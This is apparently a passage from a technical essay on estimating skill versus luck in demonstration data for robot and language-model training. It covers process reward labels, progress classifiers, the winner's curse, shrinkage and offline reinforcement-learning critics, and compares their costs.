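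Sampling more continuations doesn't help detect lucky guesses. If a model guesses a digit of π correctly, the share of continuations that reach the right answer jumps from a tenth to all of them, so the guess looks like the best step in the solution. Continuations measure only whether the text so far leads to the right answer, so a reader has to judge whether the step follows from the earlier ones. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that labels from continuations generally produced worse checkers than labels from people or from a language-model judge.

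A model judge is cheaper than a human one, but its mistakes can affect the results. In coding experiments by Slinko and colleagues, leaving out steps that a judge had marked as harmful in passing attempts lowered the score.

Robot researchers score steps too. *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 with deliberate mistakes and retries. All 200 succeeded, so a success filter would have kept every one. The paper compared RECAP-style labels with a classifier that looks at two camera images and judges whether the second shows real progress. Each policy had 30 trials per task.

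| Training | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| Clone all 200 demonstrations | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| RECAP-style labels | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Progress classifier, same kind of text label | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Progress classifier, label fed directly to the network that chooses movements | 90.0% | 56.7% |

With 30 trials, the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but the difference between the first and last rows is too large for that. The RECAP-style labels may have done worse because they were too strict. When stacking bowls, they rejected 29% of the useful frames, compared with 21% for the classifier. Neither method tests whether progress came from skill, so a lucky bounce that moves a bowl into place would still count as progress.

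*Large Reward Models* (2026) uses progress scores to edit the data instead. It repeats the best attempts in the training set, cuts others off shortly after their best moment, and drops the rest. This can save the useful beginning of an attempt that failed at the end.

### What failed attempts add

Successes alone can't reveal a success rate, because they don't show how often an action was tried. The earlier case of a good action that is rare in the records makes this concrete. Out of 100 attempts:

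| | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good action | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Bad action | 9 | 81 | 10% |

A developer who counts the failures as well as the successes can tell which action is better without collecting new data. The crashes that a filter removes from driving data are useful for the same reason.

But a failed attempt may contain good decisions, just as a successful one may contain mistakes. Kripner and Straka's critic gave positive labels to 48% of the moments in failed attempts and 72% in successful ones. Labelling every moment of a failure as bad would mislabel many actions that were fine. Dong and colleagues avoid this by using failures to train the critic, which can compare similar actions across many attempts. They think this is why their method kept improving after the filter's results levelled off. Kripner and Straka saw no measurable benefit from failures,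 so developers can't assume failures will help after a single round.

### The winner's curse

An average over a few attempts still contains some luck, and a developer who picks the highest of many averages tends to pick a lucky one. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose 20 demonstrators all succeed exactly half the time, and each makes ten attempts. The highest success rate in the group will be 79% on average. If the developer picks that demonstrator and collects new attempts, their success rate will average 50%.

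In this example the mistake only creates false hope, because all the demonstrators are equally good. When some actions have been tried much less than others, it can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose a developer has tried one action 100 times, with 70 successes, and 20 others three times each. If the true success rate of each of the 20 is 50%, there is a 93% chance that at least one of them succeeded all three times. Choosing the action with the highest observed success rate would then replace a good action with a worse one. High variance in the averages causes the same problem here as high variance in the returns did when a filter kept only gambles.

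Shrinkage deals with this case, since it puts the well-tested action's success rate at 68% and that of an action with three successes in three trials at 62%. If the starting distribution matches the real spread of skill, shrunken estimates are right on average even for the winner. In the example with 20 equally skilled demonstrators, Beta(5, 5) assumes too much spread and reduces the winner's 79% only to about 64%. A second set of trials gives an unbiased estimate without assuming a starting distribution, but the developer has to pay for those trials.

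Critics have the same problem on a larger scale, because they compare huge numbers of actions, including some that nobody tried. Critic-regularised regression and IQL limit the problem by training only on recorded actions. Many critics also use double Q-learning, which trains two estimates to reduce overestimation. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that removing double Q-learning from critic-regularised regression cut performance by 20.8%.

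Estimating an action's advantage too cautiously can hurt performance. Wang, Novikov and colleagues noticed that averaging only a few alternatives could overstate the advantage, so they also tried comparing each action with the best alternative they had drawn. This helped on several easy tasks, but the running humanoid's score dropped to 226, below the 382 from cloning all the data.

If a critic memorises the result of each recorded action, it no longer averages over outcomes. It assigns a lucky win its full payoff, and the method becomes an outcome filter again. Kripner and Straka's first critic memorised its training attempts and did no better than chance on new ones. They replaced it with a smaller network, trained it for one pass over the data, and checked it on attempts it hadn't seen.

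Other errors remain however much data the developer collects:

- *Distance from the goal.* *ProgVLA* (2026) cautions that its own advantage estimate may mostly reflect how close an attempt is to completion, and not how good the action is.
- *Ambiguous goals.* In *CounterAlign* (2026), the estimated advantage dropped slightly after a robot had correctly grasped a bottle, possibly because the recorded attempts placed the bottle in two different locations.
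- *A poor baseline.* *D&A* (2026) calculates "advantage" as the return from one attempt minus the average over the whole dataset. That number includes all the luck that followed the action, and it also rewards easy starts.

Such critics can still be useful. *AWLS* (2026) added noise to half the actions in four robot-hand datasets, and its critic gave the clean actions 2.1 to 2.6 times as much weight as the noisy ones. But a developer should test a critic on held-out attempts, including some where a good action had a bad result, before using it to choose demonstrations.

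### What the estimates cost

A success filter needs only the check at the end of each attempt. Each way of estimating skill adds something to that:

| Method | Main extra cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Many trials for every choice | The developer can't recreate the situation |
| Demonstrators' records | Names and all results, including failures | Unequal tasks, or bad habits in good demonstrators |
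| Critic | Another network, and attempts set aside to test it | Memorisation and systematic error |
| Separate estimate of luck | A model of what else could have happened | A poor model |
| People checking steps | Expert time | Disagreement about what counts as a mistake |
| Repeated continuations | Many extra answers per solution | Credit for lucky guesses |

Demonstrators' records are the easiest place to start, as long as the developer has kept the names and the failures. Repeated attempts make sense for a few important choices in a simulator. A critic takes more work to build, but it can be used for every situation in the data.

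A plain filter is often enough when the demonstrators are mostly skilled. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) notes that offline reinforcement learning suits large datasets of mixed quality, while successful robot demonstrations are easier to collect and select. A filter can also suffice when luck affects all actions about equally and new attempts are easy to make, because further rounds make up for its slow progress. A filter is a poor choice when the worse action has more variable returns or failures are very rare.

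The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends cloning as the first baseline for any method that learns from fixed records. If a critic can't beat cloning, either the data contains too little information or the critic may be overfitting. Also comparing the critic with success-filtered cloning, on the same attempts and with enough trials to detect the expected gain, would show whether the critic is worth the extra work.
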